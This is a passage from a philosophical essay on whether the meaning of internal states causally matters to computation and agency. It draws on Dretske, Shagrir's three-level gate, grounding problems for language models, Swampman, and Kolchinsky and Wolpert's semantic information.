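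Dretske also identified behaviour with the whole process in which an internal state causes a bodily movement, rather than with the movement alone. In Lalor's example, two women run with the same strides, but they are doing different things because one is fleeing a charging rhinoceros and the other is trying to win an Olympic medal. If behaviour is the process, then whatever set up the process is a cause of the behaviour and not only part of its background.

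Lalor objects that this account lets meaning influence patterns of behaviour but not particular acts. Dretske can explain why a woman's beliefs about bread tend to lead her to the kitchen, but he concedes that on any one occasion an otherwise identical state without that meaning would have had the same effect. The objection is especially pressing for a trained network, because its past can affect what it does today only through its fixed weights and its current input.

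A defender can say that all structuring causes work this way. The electrician wired the house years ago and still helps to explain why the bell rings. That seems right, but timing is also a problem. If *h* means that the battery is low because training kept it for tracking low batteries, then it did not have that meaning until training had done so. A correlation between a high *h* and a low battery shaped the weights. The correlation helped to give *h* its meaning, but it is not itself a meaning, since a correlation cannot be false. Dretske has shown that the facts that give a state its meaning can help to explain behaviour, but it takes a further step to say that the meaning itself helps to explain it.

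Colin Allen, whom Lalor also discusses, tried to give meaning a role in the present. A shopkeeper accepts a forged twenty-dollar note because it looks right, so whether the note is genuine makes no difference to that sale. But forgeries work only because most notes are genuine. If forgeries became common, shopkeepers would stop trusting a note's appearance. In the same way, a brain state without content might have its usual effects only because most states of its type have content.

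The comparison depends on shopkeepers noticing forgeries and changing their habits. An animal that keeps learning might similarly stop responding to a signal that is no longer reliable. A network with fixed weights cannot do this unless somebody retrains it.

### Changing what a state is about

Michael Rescorla thinks all these replies concede too much. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he calls the claim that computation responds to form and not to meaning "an ungrounded philosophical dogma". He relies on the interventionist account of causation, under which a gas's temperature is relevant to its pressure because we can change the pressure by heating the gas.

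Rescorla thinks the effect of intervening on content depends on where the content comes from. States of an ordinary digital computer have only *derived* content, which they get from people who interpret them. If an accountant decides that the numbers in a spreadsheet stand for euros instead of dollars, the spreadsheet still does the same sums. Human thoughts have *original* content, which comes partly from their role in the thinker's mind and from the thinker's interactions with the world. To turn a woman's desire for water into a desire for orange juice, we would have to replace one mental representation with another, and she would then go to the fridge instead of the tap. So at least some interventions on content change behaviour.

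Rescorla and Schweizer read the definition of computation differently. Schweizer stresses that a person can follow the rules without knowing what the symbols mean. Rescorla points out that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, leaves open what its symbols are and does not require anyone to identify them by form alone. Both observations are correct. A person may be able to follow a rule without knowing what its symbols mean, even if their meaning partly determines which symbols they are. Rescorla accordingly rejects the view that digital computation is the manipulation of formal syntax in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), where he develops his solution.

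Switching from water to orange juice changes the vehicle as well as the content, and a test that changes both cannot show which one mattered. Suppose a builder's yard paints its heavy bricks red and its light ones yellow. If we replace a yellow brick with a red one before somebody throws it at a window, the window is more likely to break. The colour looks relevant because it goes with the weight.

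Rescorla can answer that interventionists don't require every change in a cause to change the effect. Replacing Oscar's thought about H₂O with a thought about XYZ makes no difference to what he does, but replacing it with a thought about orange juice does, and one such change is enough. Defenders of patterns as causes gave a similar answer, since nobody can move *h* across the threshold while keeping its exact value the same. But content is in a weaker position than patterns, because an experimenter can hold form constant and vary content, as with the two robots, and the behaviour stays the same.

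Rescorla would question here whether there is a separate form to hold constant. He thinks many mental representations are "semantically permeated": a representation of water, for example, is the representation it is partly because it represents water. This may be a good way for psychologists to classify mental states, but it is harder to apply to a trained network, where an engineer can read every activation and weight without first deciding what any of them represents. Rescorla's view also leaves the status of trained networks open. He takes digital computers as the standard example of derived content, which on his account does nothing, but he sets aside the case of a really sophisticated robot.

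### Whether form is purely internal

Figdor instead disputes an assumption made by the argument's supporters, that only *intrinsic* properties of the brain, or properties that these fix, can have effects. An intrinsic property is one that a thing could have whatever its surroundings were like. Fodor thought it mad to classify brain states partly by their surroundings. Figdor replies that we have no good scientific reason to assume that all neural structure is intrinsic, and that what counts as the same structure may sometimes depend on the environment. For example, a neuroscientist who calls a cell an edge detector classifies it partly by what lies outside the head.

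Figdor also notices that philosophers use "syntax" for two things. One is a physical property of a representation, such as being a certain pattern of neural activity. The other is a more abstract property, such as working as a noun, which many physical patterns could have. People who say that computation responds to syntax usually explain the causal power of the abstract property by the physical one that realises it. Figdor argues that if this is a good explanation for syntax, nobody can consistently reject the same kind of explanation for meaning, provided that meaning depends on neural structures. She claims only that the computational model of the mind allows meaning to have effects, not that it does.

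A change in classification probably cannot do this much. A hollow in wet sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, so being a footprint is not an intrinsic property. But a hollow of the same shape dug with a spoon would hold the same amount of water. Calling the first hollow a footprint identifies its origin without changing its effects on the water. Someone who agrees with Figdor about edge detectors can likewise say that the cell's signals would have the same effects on the next cell whatever had triggered them.

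Lalor answers this kind of objection by describing the effects differently. Theo's want moves his fingers, but it also gets him briquettes, through a telephone directory, a dealer and the dealer's knowledge of the product, and these mechanisms are as physical as his brain. To explain why he keeps ending up with briquettes, whichever shop he uses and however he travels, we need to mention his tie to briquettes. Colin McGinn, whose view Lalor opposes, would say that the surroundings explain what Theo ends up with, but that his states act on the world only through his muscles, and that a twin's muscles would move in the same way.

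This dispute also arises in practice with trained systems. Whether a warehouse robot "reaches the charger" depends on the dock as well as on the network. An engineer who records only motor commands will find that content makes no difference to them, but if she records whether the robot recharges, she may find that the tie between *h* and the battery explains a great deal about that outcome.

### Imitation and gloss

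Daniel Dennett accepted the second premise and asked why it should worry anyone. He called a mechanism that operates on form a *syntactic engine*, and thought that a *semantic engine*, which would respond to meaning directly, is physically impossible. Brains are syntactic engines that mimic semantic ones. Evolution and learning favour brains whose formal steps match what their states mean, and Dennett described a "reliable pre-established harmony" (quoted by Lalor) between meanings and the structures that do the causing. We can therefore predict what a woman will do from what she believes, although the content of her belief causes nothing.

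Critics complain that this turns beliefs into useful fictions. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, argues that a basic shortcoming of Dennett's approach is that it seems to give beliefs and desires no causal role, and proposes treating them as causes in the interventionist sense. If changing a belief always means changing something in the believer's brain too, the difficulty about red and yellow bricks also applies to this proposal. Another complaint is that "mimic" suggests a contrast with something genuine. If nothing could be a semantic engine, then a person mimics one in exactly the sense that a network might, and the test for agency has to assess how good the imitation is.

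The test would still have some value, because some imitations are better than others, and the difference shows when form and content no longer match. The warehouse robot fails as soon as someone changes its sensor. A robot with a second way of measuring charge could detect the conflict and stop relying on *h*. It would still be a syntactic engine, but its behaviour would fit the facts about its battery in a wider range of circumstances.

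Frances Egan also denies content a causal role, but explains more fully what people use it for. Many philosophers hope to find a natural relation, causal or evolutionary, that makes a vehicle represent one thing and not another. *How to Think about Mental Content* describes this project as part of the received view. Egan thinks that the science does not depend on finding such a relation. A computational theory of navigation, for instance, might say that some part of an animal's brain performs mathematical integration, which adds up many small changes. That description is formal. If a scientist adds that the result represents how far the animal is from its nest, this addition is a *gloss*. It connects the mathematics with the animal's surroundings and shows why integrating helps the animal get home.

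Egan is a realist about the vehicles and the function they compute, but not about content. Her position is more stable than Schweizer's claim that theorists project all content from outside. Theorists can project a meaning only by thinking, and their own thoughts would need content for the projection to mean anything. But a weak point in Egan's view is its assumption that we can say which mathematical function a system computes without first saying what its states are about.

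### One gate that computes two functions

Oron Shagrir argues that we often cannot, and gives an example in *Content, Computation and Externalism*. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each carrying from 0 to 10 volts. A voltage under 2.5 counts as low, one from 2.5 to 5 as middle, and one above 5 as high. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case.

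To say what the gate computes, we have to sort its voltages into 0s and 1s. High is 1 and low is 0. The middle voltages could go either way:

| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
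| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) hold that the dynamics of a physical system only rarely determine which function it computes.

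Schweizer's program for "or" showed that swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 turns one function into another, though one can dismiss that as relabelling because the same voltages are still grouped together. The three-level gate is harder to dismiss because the groupings themselves differ. A voltage of 3 is grouped with a voltage of 1 in one case and with a voltage of 7 in the other, so which physical states have the same form depends on the grouping. The formality condition presupposes that a state's form is settled before its content is considered.

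### Whether content settles the function

Shagrir believes that content settles whether the middle level counts as 0 or 1. Suppose we connect the gate's inputs to a second three-level gate, which computes "exactly one of the two" when middle counts as 0. With that grouping, the two gates together add two binary digits. For 1 and 1 they give 1, 0, which is binary for two. When middle counts as 1, both gates compute OR and the device does not add. Somebody who uses the device for addition therefore has to count middle as 0. The task determines the grouping, and Shagrir observes that we specify tasks by their content, which here is numbers.

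He thinks brains are similar. A neuron's signal might range from 0 to 10 millivolts, staying below 5 when the animal sees something green and rising above 5 when it sees something red. The natural place to divide its signals would then be at 5. If the signal instead stayed below 2.5 for one colour and rose above 2.5 for the other, the natural place would be 2.5.

One objection is that the gate computes a single function with three values, from which both AND and OR follow. Shagrir replies that scientists do not classify systems this way. Suppose that Mary and Paul both judge depth by comparing the images in their two eyes, but one of Mary's neurons has three stable levels while the corresponding neuron in Paul has two. A theory of vision would describe them as performing the same computation. If it had to mention every structure that each brain implements, it might never generalise from one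 person to another.

Egan's reply to Shagrir is more damaging. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate that controls a mechanical arm. In one set-up, the arm moves if either of two touch sensors fires, and we say the gate computes OR. In the other, the sensors work with different voltages, the arm moves only if both fire, and we say the gate computes AND. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the set-ups differ in which voltages reach the gate, and that the gate's causal organisation determines how it responds to them. These causal facts fully explain the difference, without any appeal to content.

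*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), by Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, supports another way of doing without content, which is to appeal to the system's function. The function of the arm's controller might be to respond when something touches either side, and this could fix the grouping even if the voltages represented nothing. Shagrir argues by elimination, so he needs to rule out every alternative to content. He rules out the system's internal properties and the mechanisms that connect it to the world, and concludes that what remains belongs to content. If a system can have a function in an environment without having content, he has missed an alternative.

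### Whether that would make content a cause

Suppose Shagrir is right that content determines which function the gate computes. Harbecke and Shagrir argue that content can then be causally relevant even though computation is insensitive to it. One way to develop the idea is to consider an output of 3 volts. The gate has produced a 0 if the content of its states makes middle count as 0, and a 1 if it makes middle count as 1. Changing the content while keeping every voltage the same would therefore change which digit the gate produced. Content would determine which computation the gate performs, without the computation ever responding to content. The fourth premise of the sensitivity argument would then be false.

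But determining what something counts as is different from causing it. When a man dies at sea, his wife immediately becomes a widow, though his death has not yet caused any change in her. Content might relate to the gate in the same way. It would determine whether the output counts as a 0 or a 1, but the output is 3 volts in either case, and the voltage causes an attached motor to turn or stay still.

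Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral about how higher-level causes relate to physical ones, so they can reply that psychologists want to explain additions and choices, not voltages. In those explanations the outcome of interest is the 0 or the 1. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on how we describe behaviour. Content makes a difference to the behaviour almost by definition if we describe it in terms that already involve content, such as "adding two numbers", but has yet to make any difference if we describe it as a motor turning.

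Shagrir himself points out the further limit that only abstract features of content affect the grouping, such as whether the objects that go with two signals belong to the same class. The computation is the same whether the classes are green and red things or round and rectangular ones. By this standard the two warehouse robots compute the same function, since "low" and "not low" divide the values of *h* at the same point whether they apply to batteries or to tyres. Indeterminacy could therefore give content some influence over what a system computes without making the computation differ between a robot that acts on a low battery and one that acts on a soft tyre.

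The robot's docking routine has a threshold at 0.5, which determines how to group the values of *h*. Larger networks often have no single threshold that divides a unit's values into two types, because a unit usually passes its exact activation to many other units, each of which multiplies it by a different weight. A researcher who says that such a unit computes the AND of two features has chosen a threshold herself, and another researcher could choose a different one for the same activations and conclude that the unit computes OR.

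## How a trained system's internal states could come to mean anything

The warehouse robot can respond to what *h* means only if *h* means something. An engineer can treat *h* as a sign of low charge, but *h* would then derive its content from her interpretation. For the robot to act on a meaning of its own, *h* would need original content, which doesn't derive from other content. Piccinini points out that some states must have original content if anything has content at all, because otherwise each state would derive its content from another without end. Philosophers disagree about where original content comes from and whether a trained network could have it.

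### Functions that come from training

An internal state needs more than a correlation with something to represent it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, and a high *h* carries information about the battery in a similar way. But smoke represents fire only for something that uses it to find out about fire. Correlation alone also can't explain error. If *h* meant whatever made it rise, the robot could never be wrong, even after the sensor swap. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that many theories of content therefore also appeal to a state's history. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their *historical function*, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge.

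Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea developed well-known versions of this idea. Dretske bases a state's meaning on what the state indicated when learning gave it control over a movement. Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, and asks what had to be true for the resulting behaviour to do any good. On her account a state can be false most of the time. Prey animals often flee when there is no predator, but their alarm still means "predator", because natural selection kept the alarm due to the occasions when there was one.

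Shea asks which relation between a state and the world a system *exploits*, meaning the system succeeds at its task because the relation holds. This relation can be a correlation or a similarity of structure, like the one between a map and a town. Shea also accepts that learning can supply the history his account requires without natural selection, which makes the account easier to apply to a network.

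Suppose the robot's network starts with a weight of 0 and a constant of 0, so *h* is 0.5 whatever the battery reading. The engineers have records of earlier trips. Each record has a reading *c* and a label *y*, which is 1 if the robot ran flat soon afterwards and 0 if it did not. The *loss*, a measure of the network's error, is −ln *h* when *y* is 1 and −ln(1 − *h*) when *y* is 0. Gradient training changes the weight and the constant in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With a step size of 1, each record contributes these changes:

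change in weight = −(*h* − *y*) × *c*

change in constant = −(*h* − *y*)

In one record the reading was 0.1 and the robot ran flat, which raises the weight by 0.05. In another the reading was 0.9 and the robot kept going, which lowers the weight by 0.45. The changes to the constant cancel out. The weight is now −0.40, and the average loss on the two records has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62. Many more steps on many more records could take the network to its final weight of −10 and constant of 3.

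If a loose wire had made the readings random, readings of 0.1 and 0.9 would each have come with a flat battery half the time. The changes to the weight would have cancelled out, leaving it near 0. So the network has its negative weight because low readings went with low batteries. That relation lowered the loss, and on a historical account it gives *h* the function of indicating a low battery.

What *h* means depends on the source of the labels. Suppose an engineer ignores the records and writes a program that labels every reading below 0.3 as "low". Training could produce the same weights. But the loss would have fallen just as far if the sensor had been faulty and all the batteries full, because the labels depended only on the readings. Training therefore kept *h* because it tracked the reading. On a historical account, *h* means "the reading is low", and this is still true after the sensor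 swap.

Even good labels can also leave it unclear what a state means. Piccinini describes a long dispute about whether a signal in a frog's brain means "fly", "something small, dark and moving" or "food". Similarly, if a charge below 30 per cent always occurred with a low voltage and an approaching breakdown in the robot's records, those records give no reason to choose one of the three as the state's meaning.

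The historical account requires only that a state's relation to the world help explain why the state has its effects, and the comparison with the loose wire provides such an explanation. The account can therefore apply to gradient training even if gradient training is not a kind of selection. One might doubt that it is, since evolution keeps some variants and discards others, while gradient training adjusts a single network. If a weight kept its random starting value throughout training, or changed only as a side effect of other changes, it has no historical function because there is no such explanation of its effects.

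### Text or the world

A language model begins as a text predictor. It assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A model of this kind receives only text. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the *symbol grounding problem* by imagining trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which would only lead from one string of unfamiliar shapes to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that networks face the same problem with vectors, the lists of numbers they compute with.

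Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts answering each castaway as if it were the other. Its answers may make sense to them, but it does not know what a coconut is, so the word "coconut" in its messages seems to get its meaning only from the people who read it.

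Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière are interested in *referential* grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it is about. Other researchers mean a connection with sensory images, other words, an understanding that two speakers share, or a database. These other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, so they do not explain how any representation is about the world.

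Adding pictures to the training data therefore does not solve the problem by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But, like a text predictor, it would have learned only from data that people produced through their own contact with the world.

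Similarity of structure is not enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed the language model GPT-3 some colour words paired with RGB codes, the numbers that specify a colour on a screen. GPT-3 then gave good codes for other colour words, which suggests that its representations of the words are structured much like the colours. But structural matches are easy to find. The possible values of *h* match the depth of water in a draining bath as well as they match the charge of a battery.

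The causal part of the account is easier to satisfy. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others, through a chain that leads back to the uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain.

The historical part is harder. Suppose a state in a text predictor becomes active in passages about Australia's government and makes "Canberra" more probable. Training kept this state because "Canberra" was the word writers used. If they had all believed the capital was Sydney, a state favouring "Sydney" would have lowered the loss just as much. The text predictor's success in training depended on matching the text, so it is like the robot whose labels came from a program.

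Writers did use the word "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, but a comparison with the frog suggests that this is not enough. A frog that snapped at a dark pellet got no food, so snapping helped only when the dark speck was food. A text predictor's loss, by contrast, is equally low for a true sentence and for a false one that everybody writes. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise treat next-token prediction as a function within language, which may connect words with other words but seems unable to connect them with things.

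They think later training can supply a suitable function. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the model so that its answers score well on those predictions. The rankers usually have instructions to favour truthful answers. An answer then succeeds partly because it fits the facts, so the model acquires the function of making true statements and misrepresents when it fails to do so.

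But raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all make the same mistake, the false answer gets the higher score, just as "Sydney" would have if the writers had been mistaken. The argument is more convincing when raters check the facts, and more convincing still when the reward depends on the facts directly, as when a developer rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly. The argument also applies first to the model's answers, and an internal state shares their function only if training kept or changed that state because it helped produce true answers.

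Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a function can arise while the weights stay fixed. When a user gives a model a few colour words with their codes, the model temporarily learns the task from those examples, and its next answer can be right or wrong about a colour. However, the standard for success comes from the user's request, so it is less clear that the function belongs to the model.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that a theory of referential grounding is only a description in language, and that a description of grounding is not grounding. That is correct, but a network could still meet the conditions the theory describes, just as a description of digestion can be true of a stomach.

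Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network's content isn't derived merely because human beings chose the training data, the loss and the standards for ranking. On their view, those choices affect how the network gets its content, not whether the content is its own. A pupil's thoughts about uranium are her own even if a teacher chose the syllabus. But the pupil had aims before she met the teacher, while the network's only standard of success came from other people. The network's content is derived if a function has to serve the system that has it, but can be original if a suitable history is enough.

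### Functions from designers, deployers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the functions of an AI system's internal states depend on what people want the system for, not on its training history. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A state inside the chatbot then gets its function from how it contributes to answering them. If it helps produce correct answers by carrying information about governments, carrying that information is its function, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

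Nobody designs the individual states of a trained network, and Hurshman has argued that engineers cannot give functions to components if they have no beliefs about how those components work. The proposal's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates helped the concrete survive.

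The proposal suits researchers who study the inside of networks, because they usually want to explain how a component contributes to what a model does now, or why the model fails at it. In the robot whose labels came from a program, *h* is about the sensor reading on a historical account. But the owner uses the robot to deliver parcels, and *h* contributes to this by tracking the battery, so after the sensor swap she can say that *h* misrepresents the battery.

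Content of this kind would be derived, because it depends on what people want from the system. But it would not depend on how anyone interprets the state, and the owner could be wrong about what *h* contributes. Piccinini's account of functions has a similar consequence. He thinks a part of an organism, or an artefact that an organism builds or uses, has a function if it makes a stable contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction.

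It is hard to say what a shared system represents when its users have different purposes. A doctor might use a model to get facts while a novelist uses it to write fiction, so the same internal state could count as a misrepresentation for the doctor but not for the novelist.

Deriving the content of a network's states from a user's purposes raises a more serious problem if we want that content to explain behaviour. Training is a structuring cause of what a network does, so the relations that mattered in training help to explain its present behaviour. A purpose that a user adopts this morning does not explain how the network got its weights. If she adopted a different purpose, the contents of its states might change, but its response to the same input would not. The designers' purposes may have guided the training, but in that case the training history explains the behaviour.

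### Symbols and their interpreters

A more radical view is that a computer contains no symbols until somebody interprets it. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a way of describing physical processes and requires a *mapmaker*, an agent with experiences who divides continuous physical states into a finite alphabet. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage on its own, but according to Lerchner, only a mapmaker can treat 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol and connect that symbol with a concept.

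Lerchner illustrates this with a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence can be interpreted as a melody, as the same melody played backwards, or as a stream of share prices. Nothing about the voltages makes one of these interpretations correct. All content in a computer would then be derived, and Lerchner agrees with the sensitivity argument that such content would have no effects.

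The example shows that voltages alone do not determine a meaning. This is consistent with historical accounts, on which meaning also depends on how a system was related to its surroundings in the past. We can decide to read *h* as a share price, but this does not make it true that training kept *h* because it tracked share prices.

The computations we can attribute to a device are also limited. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers mappings between a physical system and a computation that preserve causal relationships, including what would have happened in other circumstances. A mapping that fits one sequence of voltages can fail this requirement by giving the wrong result for a different starting state. More than one mapping can still meet it, since both mappings of Shagrir's three-level gate fit everything the gate would do.

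Lerchner also has to explain how mapmakers get their own concepts without a further mapmaker. On Lerchner's account, an organism's metabolism sorts its continuous surroundings into discrete states, and the organism does not choose the divisions. This raises the question of why training could not do the same in a network. Lerchner answers that a concept requires experience, so a network that groups data about red things without experiencing red has only a dense region in a space of numbers. The argument therefore depends on a premise that many philosophers reject, because they think unconscious brain states can represent things.

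In his paper, Lerchner argues mainly against the claim that computation can produce consciousness, but he agrees that a robot with sensors and motors solves the referential part of the grounding problem, because its symbols connect with a stream of physical data and not only with other symbols. On this view, the robot still lacks experienced meaning. Someone who thinks that reference is enough for content could accept this and still hold that *h* is about the battery.

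### Swampman and the lucky network

Donald Davidson introduced the best-known problem for historical accounts in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But Swampman's brain has no evolutionary or learning history, so on a strictly historical account none of its states means anything.

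A network can be in the same position. Suppose an engineer picks the robot's weight and constant at random from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. She has a 1 in 441 chance of picking −10 and 3, and if she does, her robot will go home at the same charge as the trained one. But on a historical account, its *h* does not mean that the battery is low and cannot misrepresent the battery either. GPT-3 has more than 100 billion parameters, too many to match by chance in practice, but the account would have the same consequence for a network that did match it by chance. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different, because it has its weights as a result of the original's training.

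Millikan and Dretske accept this consequence. Their theories are about what representations actually are, and they do not think such a theory has to match our intuitions about bizarre imaginary cases. A metal disc that looks exactly like a pound coin by chance is not a pound coin, because being a coin depends on where the disc came from, and being a representation might depend on origin in a similar way.

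The analogy fits less well if content is supposed to explain why a system succeeds. The lucky robot and the trained robot both rarely run flat because *h* rises when the battery is low. Training explains how the trained robot came to be built this way, but not why that design keeps it from running flat.

The consequence is less severe on Shea's account, because a system can acquire functions after it comes into existence, through learning or because the results of its behaviour help it persist. Swampman's states would start to acquire content soon after it left the swamp. A network with fixed weights cannot learn in this way, but people can select it. Suppose the engineer tries a thousand random networks in the warehouse and keeps the only one that gets its robot home. From then on, *h* has a history of selection and can mean that the battery is low, although no weight has changed.

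On the deployment account, the lucky robot's *h* has content as soon as someone uses the robot to deliver parcels. This is an advantage if we want identical systems in the same job to have the same contents. But if history is essential, an experiment on a network's present states is not enough to show that those states mean anything. A researcher would also have to know where the weights came from.

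### Information that a system needs to persist

The physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert wanted a definition of meaning that does not depend on history and applies to any physical system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing. They start with the *mutual information* between the system's state *x* and the environment's state *y*:

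*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Mutual information measures how much one state reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. An experimenter scrambles some of the correlation, lets the system run for a set time, and checks whether its *viability*, a measure of how well it continues to exist, has fallen. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information she can leave in place without lowering viability.

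Suppose a small underwater robot must reach a charging point within an hour or be lost. The charging point is on the left or the right, the floor is dark or pale, and a lamp is on or off. These facts are independent, and each has two equally likely possibilities, so there are eight equally likely situations. The robot's sensor has a different state for each situation and therefore shares log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information with the surroundings. The robot survives 90 per cent of the time if it goes towards the charging point and 10 per cent if it goes the other way.

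The experimenter scrambles the information about the floor and the lamp by replacing the sensor's state with one chosen at random from the four that correspond to the same side. The robot still goes the right way. When she scrambles the side as well, the robot goes the wrong way half the time.

| Information scrambled | Bits left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.9 |
| Floor and lamp | 1 | 0.9 |
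| Floor, lamp and side | 0 | 0.5 |

If the robot needs at least 1 bit to keep survival at 0.9, it has 1 bit of semantic information and 2 meaningless bits. Its semantic efficiency, the share of the information that is semantic, is one third. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the *content* of a state as the probabilities it gives for the environment after the experimenter scrambles the meaningless information. A state that goes with "left" gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four situations with the charging point on the left, and 0 to the others. Its content is therefore about the charging point, not the floor or the lamp.

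The chance of survival is one possible measure of viability, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use low *entropy*, which roughly means that the system stays within a small range of its possible states. In their examples, moving rocks to different fields makes little difference to whether they turn to dust within a year, so a rock's correlations with its field have little value. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also has little effect on it over an hour. But a bird moved to a different forest will probably not find the food it hid, so the information in its memory is valuable.

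By this definition, Swampman and the lucky network have the same semantic information as their counterparts if they are in the same surroundings. The definition is less helpful about error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, and they say its information has negative value. But content that consists of probabilities is not simply true or false. A state may make it very likely that food is on the left when the food is actually on the right. That state is misleading, but the definition gives no separate standard by which it is false.

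Now suppose success means low loss instead of survival. Engineers connect the same sensor to a network and train it to predict the colour of the floor. The network gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9, so its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Scrambling the information about the side and the lamp doesn't change the loss. Scrambling the colour makes the network wrong half the time and raises its average loss to about 1.74 bits. The semantic bit is now the colour of the floor, and the position of the charging point is meaningless, even if the robot carrying the network needs that information to survive.

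Kolchinsky and Wolpert think that a goal assigned by someone outside a system makes information meaningful to that person, not to the system. On this view, the content a network has because of its loss is derived. They admit that a scientist also has to choose the measure of viability, but argue that this choice is less arbitrary, because almost any goal requires a system to continue existing and a measure of existence can apply to every physical system.

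Judged by survival over an hour, a language model is more like the rock than the bird, because its stored weights stay the same during a conversation whether its answers are good or bad. Over a year the result might be different, because a company may withdraw a model that performs badly. The amount of semantic information therefore depends on the period and on whether "the system" means the stored weights or the model in use. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave both choices to the researcher.

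## Whether responding to content makes a system an agent

Suppose that the warehouse robot's *h* means that the battery is low, and that the robot goes home because of this meaning. The robot would then be content-sensitive, but it might still not be an agent, and other things might be agents without being content-sensitive. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several further or rival conditions for agency. Whether the systems that AI companies now sell as agents qualify depends on which conditions are used.

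### Four simple systems

A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature of the room and turns on the heating when the room gets cold. If this state has content, it is roughly "too cold", but that content is easy to change. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, summarizing an essay by Dennett, notes that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different inputs and outputs. The thermostat also didn't learn to respond to cold. An engineer who wanted warm rooms built it that way, so the purpose seems to be the engineer's.

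A spam filter can learn from labelled emails. The content that guides it is something like "this message is spam", and training, rather than an engineer, linked certain patterns of words to that verdict. However, the filter seems to lack an aim. Blocking a message may keep someone's inbox tidy, but training only compared each verdict with a label, and would have produced the same filter if nobody had ever used the verdicts.

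The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming and comparing the concentration of a chemical now with its concentration a moment ago. The content guiding it is roughly "things are getting better in this direction". Potter and Mitchell stress that the pathway from its receptors to its flagellum (the tail that drives it) does not work alone, because the state of the cell's metabolism changes how the cell responds to the same chemical. The bacterium also has something to gain, since it will die without food. But it can do little to discover its mistakes. If an experimenter added a useless chemical that fitted the same receptor, the bacterium might swim towards it repeatedly.

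A chess program responds to states that represent where the pieces are and how good each available move would be. Many programs look several moves ahead, which none of the other three systems can do. But the program is no worse off when it loses. If an engineer reversed the sign of its scores, it would search just as efficiently for ways to lose.

People who associate agency with planning will think the chess program is the best candidate for an agent, while people who associate it with having something at stake will choose the bacterium. Hardly anyone would choose the spam filter, so it is the clearest problem for the claim that responding to content is enough to make a system an agent.

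*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses a similar example against Dretske. Dretske also used his account of learned connections, like the one between the bird's hawk state and fleeing, to say which outputs are actions. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets his condition for action. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activations in the network, and training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because the pattern correlated with pandas. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal. Butlin compares it to a heart, which can perform its function well or badly without being an agent.

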